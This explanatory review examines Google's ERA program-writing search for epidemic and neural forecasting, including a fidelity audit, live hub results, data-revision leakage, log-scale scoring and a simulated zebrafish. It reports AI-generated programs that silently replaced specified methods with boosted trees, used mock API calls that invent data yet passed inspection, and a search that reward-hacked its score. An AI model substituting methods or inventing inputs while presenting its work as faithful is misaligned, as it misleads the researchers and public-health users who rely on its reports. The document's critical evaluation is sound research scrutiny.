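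HQE is the mildest case. Its program trains several base models, combines them with another model, and adjusts the result with a conformal step, all as specified. For diversity, the description suggested including Prophet and TBATS, two existing time-series methods. The program's LightGBM models are likely to make more similar errors, which weakens the case for combining them. The inspectors also noted that ERA coded the conformal step by hand instead of using the MAPIE library, but this choice of tool doesn't change the program's structure.

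One of these four programs was among the 14 that beat the hub ensemble in the three-week test, so at least one successful program had departed from its method. The supplement's chart of test scores appears to show that it was STGNN-AgACI, the only program in the audit marked "Does not Follow". A reader who saw only the name and the score would attribute the score to a graph network with adaptive calibration, but boosted trees produced the forecasts.

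If the five departures had fallen at random among the 50 programs, the chance that they would include all four co-scientist ideas would have been about 1 in 46,000. This group therefore differed from the other programs in some way. The ideas may have been harder to implement, or a stricter reviewer may have inspected them.

### Programs that made up their data

Three Deep Research programs passed with a rating of "Follow" even though their notes describe invented inputs. GenomiWastewaterFusion "uses mock API calls", which return made-up values instead of requesting data from an outside service. BehavioralSensing simulates its external data. CSTGT uses a simplified, unchanging graph of locations and a synthetic policy feature.

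A mock call can be very short. This is an invented example, not ERA's code:

```python
def fetch_wastewater(location, weeks):
    return 50 + 10 * rng.normal(size=len(weeks))   # no real measurements
```

The rest of the program could treat these numbers exactly as it would treat measurements from a sewage plant. A fitting procedure would give them little weight because they predict nothing. The forecasts might still be good because of the real admissions data, so the problem would not show up in the WIS.

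"Follow" is too generous a verdict for a comparison of forecasting ideas. A wastewater model is meant to use information from wastewater, and this program's score doesn't show whether that information helps. The verdict would be reasonable for a software prototype, since the program may have every stage the design specifies, and a user with real wastewater data could replace the mock function.

### Hybrids that kept only part of a parent

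The hybrids are harder to judge because their specifications were looser. ERA only had to combine the best parts of two parent models, so it could drop the rest. In the main text, Aygün and colleagues say they checked that each hybrid "contained relevant aspects from both parent codes", but a program can meet that standard without containing both models.

Five of the hybrids that passed seem to keep only an idea from a neural-network parent, not the network itself. The hybrid of CMU-TimeSeries and OHT_JHU-nbxd is a set of linear quantile autoregressions fitted to resampled data. Both parents combine several models, so the inspectors may have counted this as OHT_JHU-nbxd's contribution, but the note mentions no neural network. When ERA combined OHT_JHU-nbxd with boosted trees, it kept the gamma distribution that the network used for its errors and had LightGBM predict the distribution's parameters.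 The other three hybrids all use LightGBM. One combines CMU-TimeSeries with UM-DeepOutbreak, and the other two combine CMU-climate_baseline with each of the two neural models.

Two of the notes describe almost the same program. The hybrid of the climate baseline and OHT_JHU-nbxd, a neural network, feeds climatological quantiles into LightGBM. The hybrid of the climate baseline and UMass-gbqr, a boosted-tree model, feeds climatological statistics into LightGBM. If the notes are accurate, both programs used boosted trees, although the first was supposed to use a neural network.

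Three hybrids of CEPH-Rtrend_covid similarly no longer forecast directly from its renewal equation. They use its R_t estimates or other mechanistic quantities as input features for a machine-learning model. These features may be useful, but their effect on the forecast is now learned from data, so lowering R_t after a school closure would not necessarily lower the forecast.

The hybrid of UMass-ar6_pooled and UMass-gbqr fits LightGBM to the fourth root of admissions. It closely resembles the hypothetical substitution discussed earlier, but it counts as following the specified design because one of its parent models, UMass-gbqr, uses trees.

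The one hybrid marked "Partially Follow" combines JHU_CSSE-CSSE_Ensemble with OHT_JHU-nbxd. Its note lists only the three-level structure and the accuracy weights, both from the first parent. The verdict seems fair, but it is hard to see why the climate hybrid with OHT_JHU-nbxd passed, since its note doesn't mention anything distinctive from that parent either.

### How much a stricter rule changes the count

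The published notes are detailed enough for a rough recount. The table below starts from the 45 passes and adds one requirement at a time. A program fails only if its note indicates a violation.

| Added requirement | Newly failing | Still passing, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| None (published verdicts) | – | 45 (90%) |
| No invented input data | 3 | 42 (84%) |
| Replicas keep the specified calibration method | 1 | 41 (82%) |
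| Hybrids with a neural parent contain a neural network | 5 | 36 (72%) |
| Hybrids with a renewal-equation parent use the equation to forecast | 3 | 33 (66%) |
| Hybrids with a linear autoregressive parent contain a linear autoregression | 2 | 31 (62%) |

The first two requirements seem fair for checking whether the named method was tested. The last three are debatable because the prompt allowed ERA to pick the best parts. Without a written list of what each hybrid had to keep, the right figure could be anywhere from 62% to 82%.

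These numbers could be too high or too low. A one-line note can omit a component that the code contains, and eight of the 31 programs that pass every requirement have no note at all, so nothing could rule them out. One of these eight is the best program in the three-week test, the hybrid of the renewal-equation model and the climate baseline. Its verdict is "Follow", with no explanation of how it combines the two.

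### The genomics audit

Unlike the COVID-19 audit, a parallel audit of ERA's genomics programs includes repeated runs of the same specification. The task was batch integration, which removes differences between laboratories from measurements of gene activity in single cells while preserving biological differences. Aygün and colleagues ran three searches for each of ten method descriptions, plus three with no description.

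The inspectors marked 30 of the 33 programs "Follow", one "Follow + Innovative" and two "Does not follow". Of the 30 programs from searches that had a description, 28 passed (93%). Both failures were on methods whose other two runs passed, so a prompt that works once may not work the next time, and somebody has to check each program.

The first failure was in one of three runs that were supposed to implement LIGER, a method based on non-negative matrix factorisation, which breaks a large table into a small number of additive patterns. Two of the runs used that technique. The third used ComBat, an older correction method, followed by singular value decomposition, a standard way to compress a table. One of the searches given no description, which could use any method, had ended with the same combination.

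In the second failure, a run meant to implement Scanorama instead called a library function for a different method, mnnpy. The substitute took very little code, as boosted trees did in forecasting.

ComBat also appears in the program marked "Follow + Innovative", which implements a method called BBKNN. This time the program kept BBKNN and applied it to data that ComBat had already corrected. It was the best genomics program and scored 14% above the best published method. Later tests by Aygün and colleagues confirmed that the ComBat step was critical. An addition that the specification didn't request can therefore improve a program, and the label "Follow + Innovative" describes this program accurately.

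### Why the programs departed

Missing data is the best-documented reason. The COVID-19 programs had only admissions and population figures, so a program meant to use wastewater or behavioural data could only omit that part, stop with an error or invent the data. Aygün and colleagues mention removing only one machine-generated idea before ERA implemented the rest, and it was from the genomics task. Stopping with an error would have been the most transparent response, but a program that crashes produces no forecasts to score. This may have encouraged the language model to use mock data, but that is an inference from how the search works, because the audit doesn't record why the model used it.

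Time limits are a weaker explanation. The COVID-19 programs ran on ordinary processors, where LightGBM is fast and large neural networks are slow. But the neural replicas ran in the same setting, as did two elaborate Deep Research programs that passed the audit: a diffusion model with a penalty based on an epidemic model, and a three-level Bayesian model with a neural differential equation. The paper gives no evidence that the co-scientist programs ran out of time.

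The required format, a single forecasting function, may also help explain why two separate programs lost their adaptive stage, but nobody has tested this. Adaptive conformal inference needs a sequence of forecasts and outcomes, which the function would have to recreate by replaying past weeks. Split conformal prediction is easier to fit into that format.

The most general explanation is that the selection rule ignores the method description. We can only infer that the rule caused these particular substitutions, but the evidence is consistent with it. Twelve of the COVID-19 notes mention LightGBM, and only five of those programs are the replica of UMass-gbqr or one of its hybrids. The LIGER run that ended in the same place as an unrestricted search is also consistent with this explanation.

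The search trees could settle the question. If a graph network was present in an early candidate and disappeared in a revision that lowered the WIS, selection would be the likely cause. If it was never there, the language model simplified the idea from the start. Aygün and colleagues put the full tree online for one representative run per scientific problem. The COVID-19 tree in the paper comes from the season-long study, which did not specify a method to follow, so that tree can't settle the question.

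### Who judged, and by what rule

The table's caption calls the audit an expert manual inspection. The inspectors were apparently members of the team that built the system, judging by what Aygün and colleagues told Referee 5. They knew the code and the methods, but they also had a stake in the result. The list of author contributions has no entry for the inspection.

Neither the paper nor the supplement reports how many people inspected each program or how often two inspectors agreed. There are no written criteria for the four verdicts. It is also unclear whether the inspectors knew a program's WIS when they judged it. An inspector who knew that a program beat the national ensemble might have judged its shortcuts more leniently. The harsh verdict on STGNN-AgACI suggests that a good score didn't always lead to leniency, but one case can't rule out this bias.

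No referee asked for these details. When Referee 3 asked about replication, Aygün and colleagues cited both audits as evidence that repeated runs reliably follow the requested method. The genomics audit covers repeated runs, but the COVID-19 audit has one row per method and includes only one program from a season-long study that produced 14 winners.

A second review of the programs by outsiders would be more useful than further argument about the labels. The audit recorded only five departures, so a few changed verdicts would considerably alter the failure rate and the audit's usefulness for testing an automated judge. ERA's best programs are public, but the supplement prints only the eight hub descriptions, so the new reviewers would also need the exact instructions ERA received for each of the other 42 programs to check them properly.

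## Live forecasts for influenza, COVID-19 and RSV in the 2025–26 season

Google tested ERA live in the 2025–26 season by sending weekly forecasts from machine-written programs to the US hubs for influenza, COVID-19 and RSV before anyone knew the outcomes. Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) report in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* that these forecasts consistently matched or beat the hubs' own ensembles. The paper also covers two retrospective experiments on the search itself, one on the score it optimises and the other on an automated judge that checks whether programs follow the theory they are supposed to implement.

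### From a single winner to an ensemble

As in the earlier study, a language model wrote and revised the programs while a tree search guided the process. Finally, Martinson and colleagues combined programs of several types into an ensemble for the live season, whereas Google had used one winning program at a time in its replay of the 2024–25 season.

An ensemble depends less on which program got lucky in the validation weeks. It also lets the errors of different programs partly cancel, as long as the programs don't all make the same errors. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025), which analyses COVID-19 forecasting models, argues that developers should aim for this independence as well as for accuracy. A standard formula gives the size of the effect. If n unbiased forecasts have errors with variance σ², and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, then the error of their average has variance

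$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

Suppose ten programs are each typically off by 10 admissions, so σ² is 100. With a correlation of 0.2, the variance of the average is 28 and its typical error is 5.3 admissions. With a correlation of 0.8, the variance is 82 and the typical error is 9.1, so averaging ten programs is only slightly more accurate than using one.

Martinson and colleagues describe their models as methodologically diverse. If many of them were boosted trees under different names, their errors would be strongly correlated and the ensemble would improve little on the individual models.

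### Start dates and results

According to Google Research (2026), the team began submitting influenza forecasts when FluSight opened in November 2025 and joined the COVID-19 and RSV hubs late that year. Its influenza forecasts covered every state and all horizons up to four weeks. Google's entry, Google_SAI-FluEns, was still among the influenza forecasts that CDC (2026) published for 30 May.

*Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* (Dorfman and Brenner, 2026) gives the standings on 19 May in relative WIS, which sets the hub ensemble's score to 1. Models that score below 1 did better than the ensemble.

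| Disease | First live forecasts | Public leaderboard | Google's place by season average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza | November 2025 | Yes | First, ahead of the hub ensemble |
| COVID-19 | Late 2025 | Yes | First, ahead of the hub ensemble |
| RSV | Late 2025 | None as of April 2026 | First, ahead of the hub ensemble |

Google's accounts differ a little. Three weeks earlier, Google Research had put its entries "at or near the top" of the influenza and COVID-19 leaderboards, and Martinson and colleagues claimed that theirs "matched or beat" others. Both claims are more cautious than three first places. The RSV result has the weakest support. Dorfman and Brenner refer to public leaderboards for all three viruses, but Google Research said in April that RSV had no public leaderboard and cited internal analyses instead.

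The hub ensembles are hard to beat. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (2026) compared the FluSight ensemble with prediction markets, where people bet money on the outcome, between January and May 2026. The ensemble did better on all three scoring rules, and on two of them the best mixture of the two gave the markets no weight. The markets ranked at the 17th percentile among FluSight submissions.

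Google's forecasts were also part of the benchmark. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of December 10, 2025* (2025) lists Google_SAI-FluEns among 38 forecasts from 30 groups eligible for that week's ensemble. This probably matters very little, because one forecast among 38 can hardly move an equally weighted ensemble, and any movement would be towards Google's forecast, making the gap between them look smaller.

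### RSV, with little past data

The search was hardest for RSV because little past data existed. Martinson and colleagues call this a "cold start" and report that the system handled it successfully. A short record leaves fewer weeks of data for estimating each program's parameters. It also leaves fewer weeks for comparing programs, so luck plays a larger part in which ones the search selects.

According to CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation*, national RSV hospitalisations peaked in the week ending 21 February 2026. The previous season's peak came about seven weeks earlier in the season, in the week ending 4 January 2025. A program that learned its seasonal timing from that season alone would have wrongly predicted another peak around New Year. Even a longer record would not have suggested such a late date, because earlier seasons had typically peaked in December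 or January.

Google's good result in that season is therefore some evidence that its RSV ensemble did more than repeat the usual seasonal timing. Predicting the late peak in advance would have been more impressive, because a forecaster who looks only four weeks ahead sees new admissions every week and can notice in January that they are still rising. An outside score for the RSV forecasts would be useful, especially for the weeks around the peak.

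### Who keeps the score

Nicholas Reich, a biostatistician at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, runs the public leaderboards for influenza and COVID-19. He is also a consultant on Google's project and a co-author of the paper by Martinson and colleagues. This is a conflict of interest, although a leaderboard leaves less room for bias than an expert audit of code. FluSight keeps its submissions in a public repository, so other researchers can download the forecasts and score them again.

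At least one other group does score them. Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University that also competes in the hubs, plots the entries' scores. Its *Recent scores* (2026) covers Google's influenza entry and dozens of others, and Delphi has a similar page for COVID-19. The influenza page also lists a second Google model, Google_SAI-FluBoostQR, whose name suggests quantile regression with boosted trees. CDC's list of eligible forecasts from December includes Google's ensemble but not this second model.

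Average scores depend on which weeks are counted, which matters when a team joins late. Suppose the hub ensemble has a WIS of 60 in a peak week and 10 in a quiet week, for an average of 35. A newcomer that forecasts only the quiet week, with a WIS of 12, looks better on average even though it did worse in the only week they both forecast. Delphi offers a second average that uses only the weeks, places and horizons that the models have in common. This average excludes PyRenew, a CDC model, because it covers too few horizons.

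In *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, Bracher and Funk (2026), who declare no competing interests, call Google's live performance convincing. But they take the live result from Martinson and colleagues without rescoring the season, and their own analysis covers the earlier replay.

### How much the replay owed to revised data

Aygün and colleagues attributed ERA's lead over the ensemble (11% on the unrounded scores) to better forecasting rather than statistical artefacts. Bracher and Funk later measured how much ERA gained in 2024–25 from corrected hospital figures that the hub teams did not have.

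Bracher and Funk obtained the forecasts and sorted them by how much the most recent value available at the time later changed. The last column gives ERA's mean WIS divided by the ensemble's.

| Later change in the last known value | Share of state-weeks | ERA's WIS relative to the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5% to 10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10% to 25% | 22% | 0.90 |
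| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |

ERA had no lead where the data hardly changed, and by far its largest lead where the data changed most. The pattern is similar when the change is measured in number of admissions. In the 61% of state-weeks where the last value changed by ten admissions or fewer, ERA's relative WIS was 0.98.

The nine cases with the largest revisions, out of 1,430, account for 20% of the total difference in WIS between the ensemble and ERA. In those nine, the ensemble's mean WIS was 189 and ERA's was 88. Forecasts dated 28 December 2024 account for 28% of the total difference. Hospitals report late over the holidays, and the ensemble was working from figures that turned out to be badly wrong.

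Bracher and Funk conclude that leaked information explains virtually the whole gain. That is probably right, although the table alone can't prove it. Weeks with large revisions may also be harder to forecast for other reasons, and ERA could have done better in those weeks even with the data available at the time. Only a rerun with that data would separate the two explanations. Apart from that gain, ERA roughly matched the hub ensemble, which Bracher and Funk still find impressive.

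The live season removed this advantage, because Google's programs had to use the same incomplete data as everyone else. On 10 December 2025, fewer than 80% of hospitals had reported for the latest week in 29 states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the nation as a whole. CDC warned that the low reporting could make the forecasts less reliable. A program trained on fully corrected data to rely on the latest value would have been prone to error.

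Live submission also rules out the replay's other problems, such as validation weeks that overlap with the test. However, a hub records only the forecasts, so readers can confirm from the leaderboards that the forecasts were good, but not that the system wrote the models autonomously, as Martinson and colleagues say it did.

### What one season cannot show

Google submitted thousands of forecasts, but they cover only one season of three diseases and, as in ERA's three-week test, they depend heavily on each other.

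COVID-19 was the least demanding test. Its winter peak was 2.0 hospitalisations per 100,000 people, less than half the previous winter's 4.2. The summer wave had been larger, at 2.6, but it peaked in early September, before Google joined the hub. As of 4 May, CDC had seen no new immune-escape variant reach high levels during the season, so there was little evidence of whether Google's COVID-19 programs would forecast well if one did.

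CDC rated the influenza season as moderate, with a peak of 13.3 hospitalisations per 100,000 in the week ending 27 December. IZ Summit Partners' *Immunize Weekly Summary* (2026), which reports on a CDC briefing, describes a wave of influenza A that peaked in late December and a wave of influenza B that peaked in March. Forecasting the season therefore meant predicting a second wave as well as the main peak. The hub's ensemble forecast in December had a wide range, from 5,400 to 26,800 national admissions for the week ending 27 December.

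Rankings can also change a lot from one season to the next. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024) reports that the hub ensemble ranked second in 2021–22 and fifth in 2022–23. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) describes InfluPaint, which fills in the rest of an influenza season roughly as image models fill in a missing part of a picture. By average WIS, it ranked 24th of 27 FluSight models in 2023–24, but it was among the top models a year later, partly because its developers had improved the method and the training data.

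Beating one hub ensemble for one season is therefore good but not unprecedented. Matching or beating all three ensembles in the same season is considerably stronger evidence, because a fluke would have to happen three times, though the results aren't fully independent because the same system produced them all. A second season of forecasts would strengthen the evidence, particularly if it included a large COVID-19 wave.

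### Log-scale scores and reward hacking

The first of the paper's two experiments on the search is an ablation, which changes or removes one part of a system to find out what it contributes. Martinson and colleagues found that optimising a log-scale score prevents reward hacking. This ablation and the one with the judge were both retrospective. Revised data are less of a problem here than in a comparison with the hub, because both versions of the search can use the same data.

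On the log scale, the evaluator adds 1 to both the forecast and the observed count and takes the natural logarithm of each before scoring them. The 1 is there because the logarithm of zero is undefined. For a forecast that consists of a single number, the WIS is simply the absolute error, as Bracher and colleagues point out, so the log-scale score for a forecast ŷ and an outcome y is

$$\left|\log(\hat{y}+1) - \log(y+1)\right|.$$

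A forecast of 1,100 admissions in a state that has 1,000 is off by 100 on the natural scale, and a forecast of 20 in a state that has 10 is off by 10, so the first forecast looks ten times worse. On the log scale, the errors are about 0.10 and 0.65, so the second looks much worse. That makes sense, because the second forecast was double the true number and the first was only 10% too high.

Bosse (2024), in a doctoral thesis on forecast evaluation, explains that the log-scale score suits epidemics because infections grow multiplicatively. The score is a version of relative error, and it also measures how well a forecaster predicted the growth rate. Suppose admissions rise from 100 to 150 in a week and the forecast was 120. Leaving out the 1 added before taking logs, the true growth rate was log(1.5) = 0.405 and the forecast growth rate was log(1.2) = 0.182. The difference, 0.223, is also the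 forecast's log-scale error.

The link with reward hacking is that large states dominate an average on the natural scale, so a search can improve the score by getting slightly better in those states and much worse elsewhere. Here is an invented example with two programs and two states:

| | Large state (1,000 observed) | Small state (10 observed) | Mean error | Mean log-scale error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
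| Program A | 1,050 | 12 | 26 | 0.11 |
| Program B | 1,020 | 30 | 20 | 0.53 |

A search that minimises the natural-scale error keeps program B, even though B's forecast for the small state is three times the true number. If later revisions start from B, the search may go further in the same direction. The small state's health department would get a useless forecast, despite the program's very low average error. A search that minimises the log-scale error keeps program A.

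A human forecaster who submits honest quantiles for each state separately doesn't face this choice, because the best forecast for each state is the same under both scores. The logarithm preserves order, so the 0.9 quantile on one scale corresponds to the 0.9 quantile on the other. The choice arises in the search because one program has to forecast every state, often with shared parameters, so some errors must be traded off against others.

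The log scale also has weaknesses, so "prevents reward hacking" is too strong as a general claim. A forecast of 2 admissions when there were none has an error of log(3), or 1.10, and so does a forecast of 3,002 when there were 1,000. The first error is trivial to a hospital planner, but the second could waste a great deal of money. A search on the log scale could therefore improve forecasts for quiet weeks in small states and neglect the peaks that matter most for beds and staff. The score also penalizes forecasts that are too low more than forecasts that are too high by the same amount. With 1,000 admissions, a forecast of 500 has an error of 0.69 and a forecast of 1,500 has an error of 0.41. One safeguard is to report the winning program's score on both scales and for each state.

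Google Research ranked the live forecasts by WIS on log-transformed values. Bosse found with European COVID-19 forecasts that taking logarithms before scoring changes the ranking of forecasters, so Google's places might be different on the natural scale. If Google also selected its live programs by a log-scale score, it had an advantage over teams that had tuned their models on the natural scale, because it had optimised the same measure used for the ranking.

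A search can also exploit its score in ways that changing the scale can't fix. *Compile Once, Differentiate Everywhere* (2026) describes an example from FluZoo, an experiment that searches over generated programs for influenza-like illness. The search fits each program's parameters and then compares how well the programs do. If the fitting stops too early, the score partly reflects how quickly a program can be fitted, and the search chooses structures that benefit from this. The remedy was to run the fitting for longer. The search on real influenza data then fell back to the baseline model, because the data contained too little information to tell the structures apart.

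### A judge inside the search

In the second ablation, Martinson and colleagues report that an automated "judge-in-the-loop" ensures that programs keep the structure of complex scientific theories. In the original ERA study, people checked the programs only after the search had finished. A judge that works during the search can catch a program that departs from the theory before hundreds of later revisions build on it.

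A log-scale score can't do this because it still measures only the forecasts. The two changes address different problems, so a system could need both.

Using a judge to check each program against the specified design may not ensure that the winning program follows it, because a search gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. Suppose 300 of 1,000 candidate programs use boosted trees instead of the specified equation, and the judge correctly rejects 98% of those 300. Six unfaithful programs still get through. If boosted trees tend to score better, one of those six may well win, and programs revised from it could contain the same undetected substitution. Checking a single unfaithful program, the same judge would miss the problem only 2% of the time. An error rate measured on a fixed set of programs can therefore understate the risk in a search, and experts should still read the winning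 programs.

The live season doesn't show how well the judge works, because hubs don't receive the code. A judge also shouldn't be expected to improve the score of the best single program, because if it only removes candidates from a given set, the best remaining validation score can only stay the same or get worse. Any benefit for forecasting would come from the ensemble, where a weaker model can still help, as the autoregression did in Flusion.

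## A simulated zebrafish: good predictions from the wrong mechanism

An expert who confirms that a program contains a renewal equation still doesn't know whether the disease spread that way, because nobody can look up an epidemic's true mechanism. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) tested ERA's tree search on a simulated zebrafish, whose mechanism is known because somebody programmed it. The search wrote models of the fish's brain activity, and the researchers compared the connections in the best models with those in the simulation.

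### The circuit

*Artificial embodied circuits uncover neural architectures of vertebrate visuomotor behaviors* (Liu, Loring and colleagues, 2025) introduced simZFish, a simulation of a larval zebrafish about 4 mm long. The simulated fish has a jointed body, two cameras for eyes and a neural circuit. When a real larva sees stripes drift past, it turns and swims with them, a response that keeps currents from sweeping it away. The simulated fish also turns and swims with the stripes.

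The part of the circuit that ERA had to model has 36 neurons. Eight input neurons receive motion signals from the eyes and pass them to 24 middle neurons, which combine the two eyes' signals and respond to particular patterns, such as outward motion on both sides. Four command neurons then control how hard the fish swims and which way it turns.

Each input neuron has a memory. If s_t is its visual signal at millisecond t, its activity is

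$$h_t = (1-\alpha)\,h_{t-1} + \alpha\, s_t.$$

The update rate α is 0.01 when the fish rests, so the neuron keeps 99% of its activity from one millisecond to the next. During a swim, α drops to 0.002, which filters out the apparent motion caused by the fish's own tail beats. The middle neurons have no memory. The simulator recomputes their activity each millisecond from the input neurons, using a table of weights in which positive numbers excite and negative numbers inhibit. The command neurons also have memory, which changes much more slowly.

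### Two searches with the same score

The data cover 400,000 milliseconds of activity under four patterns of moving stripes. Lueckmann and colleagues divided three patterns into training, validation and test data and kept the fourth out of the search. Each candidate was a program that predicted the next millisecond of activity from the current activity of all 36 neurons and nine outside inputs (eight visual signals and whether the fish was swimming). The scoring code fed the predictions back into the program for 256 steps and averaged the absolute errors. ERA ranked candidates only by this error on the validation data. Gemini 3 Flash wrote up to 500 candidates per search.

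A control experiment shows why the visual signals were needed as inputs. Lueckmann and colleagues ran the simulator's own equations with the visual signals set to zero, and the forecasts were worse than repeating each neuron's last value. Without a stimulus, the simulated activity faded, whereas in the data the moving stripes had sustained it. With the visual signals restored, the error fell to the limit of the computer's precision. A search given only past activity could therefore have ranked the true circuit below a forecast of no change.

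The unguided search received no information about the wiring. Its prompt contained a request for causal rules instead of memorised sequences, and a warning that the test would include unfamiliar visual patterns, but programs earned no points for finding such rules.

The guided search received the same prompt with a description of the circuit added. The description divided the neurons into the three groups, matched each input neuron to its visual signal, and specified that the middle neurons don't depend on their own past. It also included a 24-by-8 true-or-false table of which input neurons connect to which middle neurons. It left out each connection's strength and whether the connection excites or inhibits. It did include the fact that swimming changes how the input neurons update, which anatomy alone would probably not reveal.

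### Measuring the connections

To find out which neurons influence which inside a program, Lueckmann and colleagues computed its effective connectivity:

$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial\, a_i(t+1)}{\partial\, a_j(t)}.$$

Here a_j(t) is the activity of neuron j now, and a_i(t+1) is the program's prediction for neuron i one step later. If raising neuron j by 0.01 raises the prediction for neuron i by 0.005, the entry is 0.5. A negative entry means inhibition. The team set all nine outside inputs to zero and averaged the table over 11 states. In each state, every neuron had the same activity, which went from 0 in the first state to 1 in the last in steps of 0.1. The connectivity error is the square root of the summed squared differences between this averaged table and the simulator's own table.

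For scale, a program that predicted no change in the 24 middle neurons would have a connectivity error of at least √24, or about 4.9. This is because each neuron's effect on itself would be 1, where the true circuit has 0. The program's forecasts one millisecond ahead would still be very good, because the middle neurons follow input neurons that change slowly.

Lueckmann and colleagues also ran an impulse test. They switched on one neuron, or all of them, and compared how the activity died away in the program and in the simulator.

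### What the searches found

The table gives the winner of each search and the median of its 50 best-scoring programs. Activity runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better in every row.

| | Unguided winner | Guided winner | Unguided median | Guided median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on familiar patterns | 0.00005 | 0.00001 | 0.00009 | 0.00004 |
| Error on the new pattern | 0.13995 | 0.00027 | 0.00833 | 0.00030 |
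| Connectivity error | 8.33 | 0.26 | 7.58 | 0.34 |
| Impulse error, fish at rest | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

On familiar patterns, the unguided winner was almost perfect and beat established forecasting models by nearly a factor of ten. On the new pattern, its average error was 14% of the full range. It had missed most of the connections from the input neurons to the middle neurons and relied on connections among the middle neurons that don't exist in the simulator. Lueckmann and colleagues call this a statistical shortcut.

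The code shows how the program could do this. Its last step blends the previous activity of each of the 36 neurons with a newly computed target, which gives the middle neurons a memory they should not have. The target comes from a network of 256 hidden values that don't correspond to any part of the fish. Gemini commented one setting with "Increased weight decay for OOD robustness", meaning that the setting was meant to help on unfamiliar data.

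The winning program from the guided search multiplies its weights by the true-or-false table, so that absent connections stay absent, and computes the middle neurons only from the input neurons. Fitting the weights to the data then recovered which connections excite, which inhibit, and their relative strengths. The program uses small neural networks where the simulator has simple formulas, so it recovered the pattern of influence but not the simulator's equations.

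Part of the drop in connectivity error from 8.33 to 0.26 comes from the guided prompt itself, since a program that obeys it cannot have connections among the middle neurons. The search did have to discover the signs and strengths of the connections. The 11 probe states are also artificial. A fish never has all its neurons equally active with nothing in view, so the unguided program could fit the data without behaving sensibly in those states. Its failure on the new pattern is stronger evidence against it.

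The gap between the winners is also larger than the typical gap. The unguided winner did about 500 times worse than the guided one on the new pattern, while the medians differ by a factor of 28. The unguided search picked the program with the lowest validation error, which generalised far worse than most programs with similar validation error.

Even the unguided programs that did better on the new pattern probably had the wrong wiring. Among the top 50, the middle half had errors on that pattern from 0.006 to 0.023, while their connectivity errors were between 7.55 and 7.73. The direct comparison of connections is much better evidence that the guided circuits were accurate mechanisms than the tests on new stimuli, which Google Research presents as showing this. The study held out only one pattern, and the programs could observe every neuron without noise, which Lueckmann and colleagues acknowledge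 is an easy setting.

### A real fish, with no known circuit

ERA had already been used on data from a real zebrafish. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) provides a two-hour recording of one larva's brain, with 71,721 neurons recorded at 7,879 time steps while the fish saw nine kinds of visual stimulus. The task is to predict the next 32 steps, about half a minute, and the score is again the mean absolute error. In the short version of the task, the model's input is only the previous four steps.

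The recording doesn't come with a known mechanism to check models against. The best possible score is also unknown, because brain activity is partly random and nobody knows how large the unavoidable error is. Of the original models, the one that did best on the short task was a neural network that predicts the raw 3D video of the brain. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) describes it as a black box that works from past activity and doesn't model how the fish's senses drive its neurons.

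Aygün and colleagues ran ERA on the short task, and its best program beat the video model at every horizon except one step ahead. A separate search for one-step forecasts produced a program that beat it there too. Both programs trained in under two hours on one modest graphics processor, while the video model took 36 hours on 16 much faster ones. Both programs forecast well, but these results don't show whether either one resembles the fish's brain.

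A third search came closer to that question. Aygün and colleagues told ERA to use Jaxley, a library for simulating neurons biophysically. The best program gave each neuron its own Hodgkin–Huxley model, a standard description of how currents through the cell membrane change its voltage V:

$$C\frac{dV}{dt} = I - g_{\mathrm{Na}}m^3h\,(V-E_{\mathrm{Na}}) - g_{\mathrm{K}}n^4(V-E_{\mathrm{K}}) - g_{\mathrm{L}}(V-E_{\mathrm{L}}).$$

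C is the membrane's capacitance and I is the incoming current. The other three terms are the sodium, potassium and leak currents. Each has a maximum conductance g and a voltage E at which it stops flowing. The variables m, h and n describe how far the channels are open.

The program departed from ordinary use of these equations by continually adjusting each neuron's biophysical parameters according to its recent activity, and by simulating the neurons separately, with no synapses between them. A learned network then corrected the results for the whole brain. Aygün and colleagues consider this a reasonable hybrid while the wiring is unknown. But they don't report a score without the correction, and a correction this flexible can make up for neuron models that contribute little. Even with it, the program only matched the ordinary time-series models and did not beat the video model.

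This is weak evidence against biophysical models. The recording has one frame every 914 milliseconds, while a nerve impulse lasts about one millisecond, so we can learn little from the data about the currents in the equation. The simulated fish also showed that a true mechanism can score badly when the inputs leave out the sensory signals that drive it.

A wiring diagram would help with the missing synapses. The ZAPBench team is reconstructing one for the same animal, and Janelia Research Campus' *Fish Fire&Wire* describes a completed diagram of a young zebrafish whose brain activity was also recorded. A guided search could use such a diagram as it did in the simulation, but researchers would still have no true connection strengths to compare the result with.

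### Fidelity and truth

The guided winner follows its specification, and the specification is correct about the simulator because Lueckmann and colleagues copied it from the simulator's circuit. Outside a simulation, a model can follow its specification and still be wrong because the specification is wrong. simZFish's circuit is itself, according to Robohub, a best-fit wiring diagram based on imaging of real fish. If part of that diagram is wrong, the guided winner is wrong about living fish even though it follows its specification and is right about the simulator.

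The same can happen in epidemic forecasting. Suppose a specification calls for a renewal equation in which people infect others exactly five days after catching the disease, but a new variant has shortened this to three. Infections are growing by 10% a day. A program that follows the specification estimates R_t as 1.1⁵, or 1.61, but the true value is 1.1³, or 1.33. Its forecasts are still perfect as long as growth stays at 10%. Then school closures cut transmission by 30%. The program lowers R_t to 1.13 and predicts further growth, but the true value falls to 0.93 and the epidemic shrinks.

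A language model acting as a fidelity judge compares a program only with its specification. It should pass this program because the code follows the specification, and the error is in the specification itself. A judge that knows about the new variant could object, but it would then be reviewing the science, a separate task that needs different evidence. For the same reason, the judge should fail a program that silently uses three days instead of the specified five, even though that program is closer to the truth.

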